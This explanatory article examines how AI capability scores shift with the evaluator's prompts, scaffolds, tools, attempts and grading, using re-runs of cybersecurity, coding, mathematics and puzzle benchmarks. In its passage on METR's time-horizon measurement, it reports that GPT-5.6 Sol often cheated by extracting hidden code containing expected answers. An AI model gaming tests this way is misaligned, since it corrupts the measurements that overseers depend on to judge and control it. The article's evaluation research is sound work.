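# How Measured AI Capability Depends on the Skill and Effort of the Evaluator

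## What a capability score measures, and what an evaluator can change

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answering graduate-level chemistry questions, repairing faulty software or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Governments and outside researchers run them to judge how useful or dangerous the model might be. The result depends on the evaluators as well as the model. They decide how to word the instructions, what software to put around the model, how much computing to pay for, and how long to spend finding out why it failed. The result can still look like a fixed property of the model because it usually appears as a percentage beside the model's name.

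Evaluators use the term elicitation for everything they do after training to bring out what a model can do on a task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes it as "part science, part craft" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a capability, but evaluators mostly use the word for what a model does under some set-up that a person could realistically build.

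### How an evaluation runs

In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a type of security exercise, the solver proves success by recovering a hidden string. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot log in to the target machine by itself. The evaluator therefore connects it to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and decides when it continues or stops. The scaffold sends the model a task description and a list of tools, perhaps only a command line. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it on an isolated computer and adds the output to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model submits a string or uses up its token budget, the cap on how many tokens (pieces of words) it may read and write in one attempt. A grader then compares any submitted string with the hidden one.

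A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually make several attempts at each task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a fairly typical design in which nine models each attempted 71 CTFs ten times, all using one ReAct scaffold, a basic loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. This produced 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute most often reports the average pass rate, the fraction of attempts that succeeded across the task set, but this average can hide important detail.

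A capability score depends on the tasks, the model, the scaffold, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that testing an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) means testing the harness and the model together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, goes further and treats a capability claim that omits its set-up as a claim about a testing configuration.

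How much of the set-up should stay fixed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, states that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same across the models compared. Prompts and settings should also stay fixed when the evaluator wants to know whether a given prompt suits one model better than another. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of has to look for the conditions under which it does best, because a poorly suited prompt gives little information about how well the model would do with a better one.

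### What an elicitor can change

The elicitor is the person, team or AI system that designs and carries out the elicitation. Much of the job is reading failed attempts and classifying each failure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts failures into three kinds in its elicitation guidelines. "Spurious" failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The rest are "tradeoffs", which can be fixed for the task at hand, but the fix may hurt performance on other tasks. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment, and where the lines between them fall depends on the skill of whoever reads the transcript.

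The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A model may stop halfway through a task and suggest that somebody else finish it, because it is acting as an assistant with a human colleague nearby. Telling the model that no one will help can prevent this. Adding the current date or an explanation of how the tools work can prevent other failures, when the model lacks a fact that every task requires. Prompts can also lower scores. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which added tools and long-term memory raised scores by 3.3 and 5.6 percentage points, respectively, while the system prompt (the standing instructions given before any task) lowered them by 2.3.

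Tools prevent failures at tasks that a language model does badly without them. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a short program instead, if the evaluator gives it a way to run one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the example of Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took more than twenty times as much computing to train.

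Scaffold changes address failures of procedure. In one of METR's examples, an agent submits its answer without checking it, with most of its token budget unused. A scaffold that displays the remaining budget and reminds the model to check its work may be enough to prevent this. More elaborate scaffolds split a task among several copies of the model or have one copy criticise another's work.

Context handling is the part of the scaffold that determines what information the model can still see after many steps. When it is done poorly, the agent keeps having to rediscover what it already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must infer. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history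 grew too long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in reporting a higher score for its own model, but the mechanism is easy to follow and both runs used the same model.

An elicitor can also allow more attempts and choose among the results, which removes failures caused by bad luck. Raising the token budget helps an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step carefully, but not one that gives up early.

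Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, can fix failures that instructions cannot. METR expects small amounts of it to remove most refusals on ethical grounds, for instance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of 164 short programming problems. After training on public code, the resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% with one attempt each, and a second round of training on correctly written functions raised this to 37.7%. The first round used 100 billion tokens, which is enough that it may have created the ability rather than elicited it. There is no sharp boundary between the two, but extra training is easiest to justify as elicitation when it is small compared with the original training and teaches the model a format or a habit more than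 a subject.

Davidson and colleagues tried to put such gains on one scale by estimating how many times more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. The answer was more than five for most of the techniques they surveyed and more than twenty for some, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost under 1% of the original training. They worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Even if the figures are only roughly right, they explain why an evaluator with a modest budget can change a score so much.

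### Repeated attempts: a worked example

The effect of extra attempts can be calculated exactly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a suite has 50 tasks. The model always solves 10 of them, solves another 20 with probability 0.1 per attempt, and never solves the last 20. With one attempt per task, the expected number solved is 10 + 20 × 0.1 = 12, a score of 24%. With 20 attempts per task, each of the uncertain tasks has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88, chance of being solved at least once. The expected number solved rises to 10 + 17.6, a score of about 55%. The model and the rest of the set-up are the same in both cases. More attempts would bring the score close to 60% but never above it, because the model never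 solves the last 20 tasks.

The formula applies to each task separately, and the results are then averaged. Applying it directly to the overall 24% would predict a score above 99% after 20 attempts. That would be right if every task had a 24% chance of success, but it is far too high for this suite. Both kinds of suite have the same average pass rate, so a published average is a poor guide to the score after more attempts. Real suites are uneven in this way too. Three of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues printed had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. After a hundred attempts, the second is almost certain to be solved, and the third has a chance of about 39%.

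Evaluators have to estimate p. Inserting the observed success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generated n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong.

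Pass@k also assumes there is a way to identify a correct attempt. In a CTF, the hidden string confirms success, but a programmer who wants one suggested function and has written no tests has no such check. Chen and colleagues measured the difference this makes with the further-trained version of Codex. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead chose one attempt without running the tests, taking the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, it passed on 44.5%. Most of the gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on having tests to identify a correct one.

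### The elicitation gap, and who or what is responsible for it

The elicitation gap is the difference between the scores that a given set-up and a better one obtain from the same model on the same tasks. If S(m, T, e) is the score of model m on task set T under elicitation e, with the scoring rule held fixed, then the gap between a first set-up e₁ and a better one e₂ is S(m, T, e₂) − S(m, T, e₁). If one team reports 20% for a model and another reports 45% for its successor, the 25-point difference is not an elicitation gap, even if the second team used a much better scaffold, because the model also changed. Finding out how much of the difference is due to elicitation would require running both set-ups on one of the two models. *Frontier Lag* distinguishes this gap from a "publication elicitation gap", its term for the same shortfall as it appears in the academic literature, where publication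 delays and limited access to models also contribute.

Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores low because of the set-up rather than a limit of the model. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires its signatories to minimise it, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An evaluator can show that under-elicitation occurred by getting a higher score from the same model, but ruling it out is much harder because there may be a better set-up that no one has tried.

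Scores can also be too high. An elicitor who repeatedly adjusts a scaffold on the same tasks may end up with one that works well on those tasks and few others. The usual protection is a set of held-out tasks, which the elicitor uses only for the final score.

A change in the scoring rule can look just like better elicitation. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate (here 50%). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. From the same runs, METR got about 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Often several things change at once.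 Anthropic's staff re-examined Claude Opus 4.5's score of 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. They found ambiguous instructions, tasks that no one could have reproduced exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After they fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of the grading from that of the scaffold, so not all of the 53-point gain can be counted as an elicitation gap.

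In elicitation, skill is choosing and repairing the right parts of the set-up, and effort is the hours, money and computing that go into it. When the AI Security Institute considers who might misuse a model, it similarly separates people's technical ability to apply elicitation techniques and their knowledge of the subject from the computing they can afford. Neither skill nor effort fully replaces the other. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, the hundredth attempt will probably fail like the first. And with a success rate of 0.005 per attempt, even an expert who has nothing left to repair needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

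*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle-game benchmark, shows how reasoning effort and harness design interact. On the foundation's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, raising the reasoning-effort setting from "low" to "max" increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. On a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, the model scored 98.0% at the "low" setting. That run cost about $21,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%. How much extra reasoning could improve the score therefore depended on how the harness handled memory. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness minimal so that it can compare different companies' models on equal terms.

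The 50-task suite shows why a final score alone doesn't show how a team achieved it. Suppose the first team's scaffold lacked a tool that half of the "never solved" tasks require, and that with this tool the model always solves those ten. A second team that supplies the tool and makes one attempt per task can expect to score 44%. A third team that keeps the original scaffold and makes ten attempts per task can expect 46%. A fourth team could get a similar score without better elicitation by using a newer version of the model or a more lenient grader. So when a later team reports a higher score than an earlier one, readers need evidence of how much of the difference came from each of the elicitor's choices, the budget, the model version and the scoring.

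## Security teams that re-ran cyber benchmarks and scored higher

Several well-documented cases in which a later team scored higher than the first report come from cybersecurity. A program can usually grade these tests without judgement calls. Comparing two reports is harder, because the later team has often changed the model or the tasks as well as the set-up. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, kept the model and tasks the same. Palisade Research did so for part of its study. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared its results with OpenAI's, although the two companies had used different tasks.

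### Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

In April 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a suite of security tests that covered exploitation, which means using a flaw in a program to make it do something its author did not intend. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) wanted to notice early if AI models became good at this. They generated most of the test programs at random to prevent memorisation, and stored a working solution for each to ensure that every task was solvable. The model had to find an input that triggered the planted flaw. In the buffer overflow tests, an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory and changes a value there. A model earned half a mark for changing the value and a full mark if the new value was in the required range. In the advanced memory corruption tests, it had to make the program crash.

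GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflow tests and 0.16 on memory corruption tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero argued that Meta had posed the tasks in an unrealistically difficult way. Meta's prompt contained a whole source file and required the model to answer with a single input string in a fixed format, without any reasoning. The model could not run the program or learn from a near miss. Glazunov and Brand proposed five principles based on their own experience of finding flaws by hand: give the model room to reason, let it interact with the program, supply the tools a human specialist would use, check every proposed solution automatically, and make several independent attempts. They had hoped a model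 would explore several hypotheses within one attempt, but found this very inefficient.

Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to submit an answer for checking, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. They also re-ran Meta's original prompt with one, ten and twenty attempts to see what repetition could achieve without the new tools. For the memory corruption tests, they added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, because crashes did not always reproduce. All the memory corruption scores in this table come from runs that used AddressSanitizer.

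| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
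| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Project Zero's headline claim of an improvement of "up to 20x" refers to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow, which rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. That result combined a better scaffold with twenty attempts, but the scaffold accounted for most of the gain. It raised the score to 0.71 with a single attempt, whereas twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. Every success in those twenty-attempt runs with Meta's prompt earned only half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

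Memory corruption scores improved less, and for different reasons. The crash detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. That gain came from a change to the test environment, so counting it as better elicitation would be misleading. With one attempt, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only 0.04 above 0.32, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 0.02. Large gains appeared only when the models had both the tools and extra attempts.

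Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the generated programs had an easy, unintended solution. A routine check crashed the program when it read an unexpected character, so a model could succeed without finding the planted flaw. After they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55 with Naptime and from 0.42 to 0.32 with Meta's prompt. Naptime still scored higher, but by less than the announced rise "from 0.24" to 0.76. The 0.24 appears to belong to a different model, since GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper was 0.16.

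Weaker models gained little from Naptime on buffer overflow tasks. After twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand attribute this to the level of ability a model needs to chain several tool calls without a mistake. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, though, much of the trouble was the prompt's wording. Meta's prompt, and at first Naptime's, didn't mention that the task required exploiting a flaw. Adding one sentence to say so raised the model's score after twenty attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

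The stronger models had not reached their limit either. Allowing 32 steps instead of 16 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's memory corruption score from 0.60 to 0.76 on the uncorrected tasks. Glazunov and Brand had not searched extensively for the best settings because doing well on this benchmark was not their main goal.

Of the re-runs discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring an elicitation gap, because it used the same benchmark and two of Meta's models, and reproduced the old result before changing anything. It undermined Meta's evidence more than Meta's practical conclusion. Glazunov and Brand still thought these tools needed substantial progress before they could matter in a security researcher's daily work. A benchmark program always contains a flaw and takes input in the same way, while much of real research is working out where to look. Meta's next edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024),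 used similar small challenges and again found no breakthrough, even in Llama 3 405B, which did best on them.

### InterCode-CTF, from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a high-school-level practice platform. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced its testing framework, describes such challenges as trial-and-error tasks that neither people nor agents can usually solve in one attempt.

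In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research set out to beat three earlier results on one benchmark. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks in the benchmark's original paper. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 (29%). EnIGMA, a scaffold that Abramovich and colleagues built around interactive tools, solved 72 of 100, though Turtayev and colleagues do not name the model it used. The Palisade agent solved 81 of 85 (95%), with up to five attempts at each task. It used GPT-4o to reason and act, and a stronger model, o1-preview, for one planning step.

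Both the model and the task set changed across these reports, so the rise from 29% to 95% is not an elicitation gap. But Palisade ran GPT-4o on the same 85 tasks in both the original set-up and the new one. In the original set-up, the model could take ten actions and saw only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut off after 500 characters. Palisade let the model see the full history, installed software the model had tried to use, and required commands in a fixed format that the scaffold could read reliably. Palisade then added a ReAct loop, and the next version had a planning step and 30 turns.

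| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 26 |
| Original | 10 | 43 |
| Redesigned, with ReAct | 1 | 71 |
| Redesigned, with ReAct | 5 | 76 |
| Redesigned, with ReAct, 30 turns and GPT-4o planning | 5 | 79 |
| The same, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 |

With GPT-4o as the only model, the number of solved tasks rose from 26 to 79. The redesign accounts for 45 of the 53 additional tasks before any extra attempts. Ten attempts added 17 tasks in the poor set-up, while five attempts added only five in the redesigned one, where fewer unsolved tasks remained.

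Splitting the 45 tasks among prompting, tools and context handling is harder. Palisade ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part of the finished system at a time. The full system solved 81 tasks. It solved eight fewer with the original command format, four fewer with ten turns instead of 30, and five fewer with one attempt instead of five. Removing the extra software, the planning step or the longer time limit for commands lowered the total by three each. These losses add up to 26 tasks, but the finished system solved 55 more than GPT-4o had with one attempt in the original set-up. The totals differ partly because no ablation removed the ReAct loop, which Turtayev and colleagues considered their most important improvement. The parts may also compensate for each other. For example, an agent with 30 turns and five attempts has time to work around a missing tool.

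The smaller losses may also be due to chance, since Palisade had seen agents solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next with identical settings. The study gives a better idea of how much the choice of model mattered. Agents solved two fewer tasks when GPT-4o replaced o1-preview for planning, and ten fewer when the smaller GPT-4o-mini was used to reason and act.

More elaborate scaffolds did not always do better. Palisade also tried Tree of Thoughts, which generates several candidate actions at each step and follows the most promising ones. With one attempt per task, Tree of Thoughts solved 62 tasks, nine fewer than the simple ReAct loop.

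The original set-up also gave a misleading ranking of models. With one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and o1-preview 49, while GPT-4o solved only 26, about the same percentage as DeepMind had reported for Gemini 1.0. Palisade never ran Gemini 1.0 in the new scaffold, so it is unknown whether it was as under-elicited as GPT-4o. Project Zero's results suggest that a weaker model might have gained much less.

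The percentages are also hard to compare because the teams counted different tasks. Palisade excluded 15 that it considered unsolvable in its environment, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. GPT-4's 40 solved tasks are therefore 40% of the full set but 47% of Palisade's. EnIGMA's 72% on the full set would be 85% on Palisade's if it solved none of the excluded tasks, and 67% if it solved all of them. That puts it between 10 and 28 points below Palisade's 95%, and an unknown part of the gap comes from differences in models and attempts. Palisade's result supports the claim that a model can do very well on this benchmark without interactive tools, but it does not show that those tools failed to help EnIGMA.

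Palisade's staff worried that their models had memorised answers, after an agent based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted the hidden string from a different task. They asked the agent to submit strings without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which the staff took as a sign that the tasks were easy. Even if all nine were memorised, excluding them would still give a final score of about 95%. Memorisation may have raised the GPT models' scores relative to Gemini's, but it cannot easily explain why GPT-4o improved so much between two set-ups. Overfitting is harder to rule out, because Palisade improved the agent over several weeks by studying its failures on the benchmark and describes no held-out tasks.

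### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported that the model's reasoning version performed about as well as the earlier o3 on security tests. One test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The model had a Linux machine with common security tools. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, so a lack of attempts probably doesn't explain the result. Another test used five simulated networks that required the model to chain several steps of an attack. It completed none of them without hints in 30 trials of each. OpenAI judged that GPT-5 did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk, but added that the scores were probably lower bounds because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

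That same month, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, described "a dramatically different reality". XBOW's platform performs penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. It gives the model tools designed for language models and runs agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, while a central coordinator assigns their work. When XBOW replaced a combination of Sonnet and Gemini models with GPT-5, the pass rate on its internal tests rose from 55% to 79%. The "doubling" in the title refers to live systems, where the new agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

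XBOW produced both of its figures by changing the model inside a fixed scaffold, so they compare models and don't measure how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. Measuring that would have required running GPT-5 on OpenAI's tasks, or on XBOW's own tasks without the platform, and the announcement reports neither. De Moor and Ziegler write that they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since XBOW sells the platform that they credit with unlocking the model's ability, and outsiders cannot repeat its internal tests. Greater use of computing may also have contributed, since the GPT-5 run used the high reasoning-effort setting, according to a note on XBOW's chart transcribed by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*.

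OpenAI also had some evidence of this ability. The same system card includes an evaluation by Pattern Labs, an outside security firm that tried to elicit the model's best performance. It found that GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 could not, and did better on those that both could solve. GPT-5 completed 17 of 18 easy challenges and 8 of 14 medium ones, but none of the four hard ones. Some of OpenAI's own results also pointed to under-elicitation. In the simulated networks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini outperformed the full model, which OpenAI thought was probably because the full model typically produced shorter runs.

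XBOW's experience makes it plausible that the difference between two models depends on the scaffold. De Moor and Ziegler recall that early reasoning models made their platform worse because the models reasoned at length before gathering information about the target. XBOW got little benefit from o3, whereas GPT-5 combined exploration with planning and wrote long, correct sequences of commands. If they are right, GPT-5's lead over o3 would be larger in XBOW's scaffold than in OpenAI's, but they give no score for o3, so the size of the difference is unknown.

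### Telling a newer model from a better scaffold

The same difficulty arises whenever a team introduces a new scaffold together with a newer model. In the earlier notation S(m, T, e), for model, tasks and elicitation, suppose the first report gives S(m₁, T, e₁) and the second gives S(m₂, T, e₂). The difference between them can be split as follows:

S(m₂, T, e₂) − S(m₁, T, e₁) = [S(m₂, T, e₂) − S(m₂, T, e₁)] + [S(m₂, T, e₁) − S(m₁, T, e₁)].

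The first bracket is the elicitation gap for the newer model, and the second is the improvement from changing the model while keeping the old scaffold. Computing either requires S(m₂, T, e₁), the newer model's score in the old scaffold, which many published comparisons lack.

Without that score, readers can even rank two scaffolds in the wrong order. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares published results on another set of CTFs, NYU CTF Bench, where D-CIPHER scored 19.0% and EnIGMA 13.5%. The survey treats the results as directly comparable and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of work among three agents. *CTFusion* (2026) reports runs of both scaffolds with the same three models. EnIGMA scored higher with each, by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1, 4.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results also depend on how well one team set up two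 scaffolds that others had built. Still, they give good reason to doubt that the three-agent design explains the published difference.

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) measured the missing baseline for specialised penetration-testing systems. They ran ordinary coding agents on a public XBOW benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each containing a hidden string. XBOW's 55% and 79% came from its internal tests, so they are not comparable with scores on this benchmark. The coding agents can write, execute and revise scripts but contain nothing designed for security. They were chosen as the baseline because the researchers reasoned that attacking a web application is largely programming.

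With GPT-5 and a limit of $0.75 per task, the coding agent Codex solved 70 tasks (67.3%) in each of two complete passes. This was 9.6 points below the 76.9% reported with the same model for MAPTA, a specialised system with several cooperating agents. With GPT-5.2, Codex averaged 79.8%, which was 5.2 points below the published 85.0% for PentestGPT V2, a specialised system with structured memory and a search over possible lines of attack.

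PentestGPT V2's published score is about 8 points higher than MAPTA's, but the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 alone improved plain Codex by 12.5 points. Compared with Codex on the same model, MAPTA's net gain was about 29% of the tasks Codex had failed, and PentestGPT V2's was about 26%. These results give little evidence that either design is much better than the other.

A specialised system's measured advantage also depends on which plain agent the evaluator compares it with. Dhakal and colleagues tried two others with GPT-5, and over two passes OpenCode averaged 53% and Pi 50%. Against Pi, MAPTA's advantage would have been almost 27 points instead of 9.6. The choice of plain agent, itself an elicitation decision, therefore changed the score by more than MAPTA's specialised design appears to have done. Part of the difference was persistence, since the weaker agents often stopped exploring earlier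 and cost less than half as much to run.

Adding security advice to the prompt lowered Codex's scores. With its default prompt, Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes. With a detailed security prompt it solved 64 and 58, and with a version that replaced more of the standing instructions it solved 60 and 68. Both security prompts cost more to run. Two passes are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the expert wording helped.

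Running Codex with GPT-5 twice closed the remaining gap to the specialised systems. It solved 81 tasks in at least one of the two passes, one more than MAPTA's published 80. It solved only 59 in both, so the result changed on 22 tasks even though the two passes had the same total. MAPTA was already slightly cheaper per task than a single pass of Codex, and the second pass widened that difference. On this evidence, specialised systems gave better value per attempt, but a plain agent could reach a similar score if the evaluator paid for a second attempt.

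These comparisons have limits. Dhakal and colleagues did not run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves, and the published results used different budgets. They had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets, so their version of the benchmark differs from the one the other teams used. Because the benchmark is public, they planted a new random string in each target, which stops a model from repeating an old answer but not from recognising the challenge. Since all their models came from OpenAI, the comparison among coding agents may have favoured Codex, an OpenAI product.

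A newer model made a larger difference than any of the specialised designs. GPT-5.5 in plain Codex solved 96 tasks (92.3%) in each pass, ahead of the 91% that PentestGPT V2 had reported with Claude Opus 4.5. Dhakal and colleagues had raised the spending limit to $5 per task for this model, but it solved 89 tasks (86%) for $0.75 or less each. That is 18 percentage points more than GPT-5 solved under a $0.75 limit.

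The scores from 2024 are out of date. Tasks comparable to those GPT-4 Turbo mostly failed in Meta's tests are no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. In August 2025, GPT-5 fell below OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability. By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, and in August 2026 OpenAI also treated GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as having high capability.

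Stronger models also make differences between evaluators harder to detect on the old benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 99 of XBOW's 104 tasks in at least one of its two passes, so even a perfect specialised system could have solved only five more, though it might have a larger advantage on harder targets.

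## Re-runs in mathematics, programming and puzzles, including scores that fell

In most of the security re-runs, a program could confirm that an answer was right. Programming benchmarks also have automatic checks, but written mathematical proofs usually need human graders. The two sides in a dispute over a set of puzzles disagreed about what should count as an answer.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

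In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix faults that users reported in real software projects, and tests check whether each fix works. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used it to predict how well future agents would perform. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, which provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.1% of the tasks in this scaffold, while the best public leaderboard entry known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

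Pimpale and colleagues call their scaffold "low elicitation" because it made no extra attempts and used no highly task-specific prompts. It did include some advice for this benchmark, telling the model to find the faulty file, fix it, write a new test and run the tests. "High elicitation" means the best publicly reported score with any set-up. The top scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or computing power, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

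Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Pimpale and colleagues do not state which one the leaderboard entry used. The October version scored 33.1% in the simple scaffold and the June version 26.9%, so the elicitation gap is about 29 points if the entry used the October version and 35 if it used the June one. Some of that gap may not carry over to other tasks, because the top entry is the best of many submissions on the same public problems, and luck and tuning to those problems may have helped it.

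The forecast depended heavily on the level of elicitation. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best models would score 54% by January 2026 with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which high-school students write complete proofs for six problems worth seven points each. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions soon after the problems appear, ran several models on the 2025 problems. According to *MathArena* (2025), the project usually uses the settings each developer recommends without further tuning, collects four answers per problem, and has two judges grade each proof independently.

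MathArena put more effort into elicitation for the Olympiad. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), each of the four answers was chosen from 32 drafts through a knockout contest, with the model judging its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models released before the competition, but scored only 31.6%, or about 13 of the 42 points.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems. They did not train it further, and they disabled web search, code and all other tools. Their scaffold works as follows:

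1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and asks for proven partial results if the model cannot finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and nearly always used them all in the first step, so the second step gives it more room to think.
3. The same model, now prompted to act as a strict grader, checks the proof line by line. It lists errors that break the argument and gaps in the justification, but does not repair them.
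4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes the check five times and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem, but they do not report the number or the cost. A solution that passed every check without revision would take at least seven calls to the model, two to write it and five to check it, with at most about 229,000 reasoning tokens. MathArena's baseline chose one winner from 32 drafts, which takes 31 comparisons, so each of its four answers needed about 63 calls if every comparison took one. A run of the new procedure that needed no revisions could therefore have cost less than one baseline answer, but revisions and restarts may have made the actual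 total much higher.

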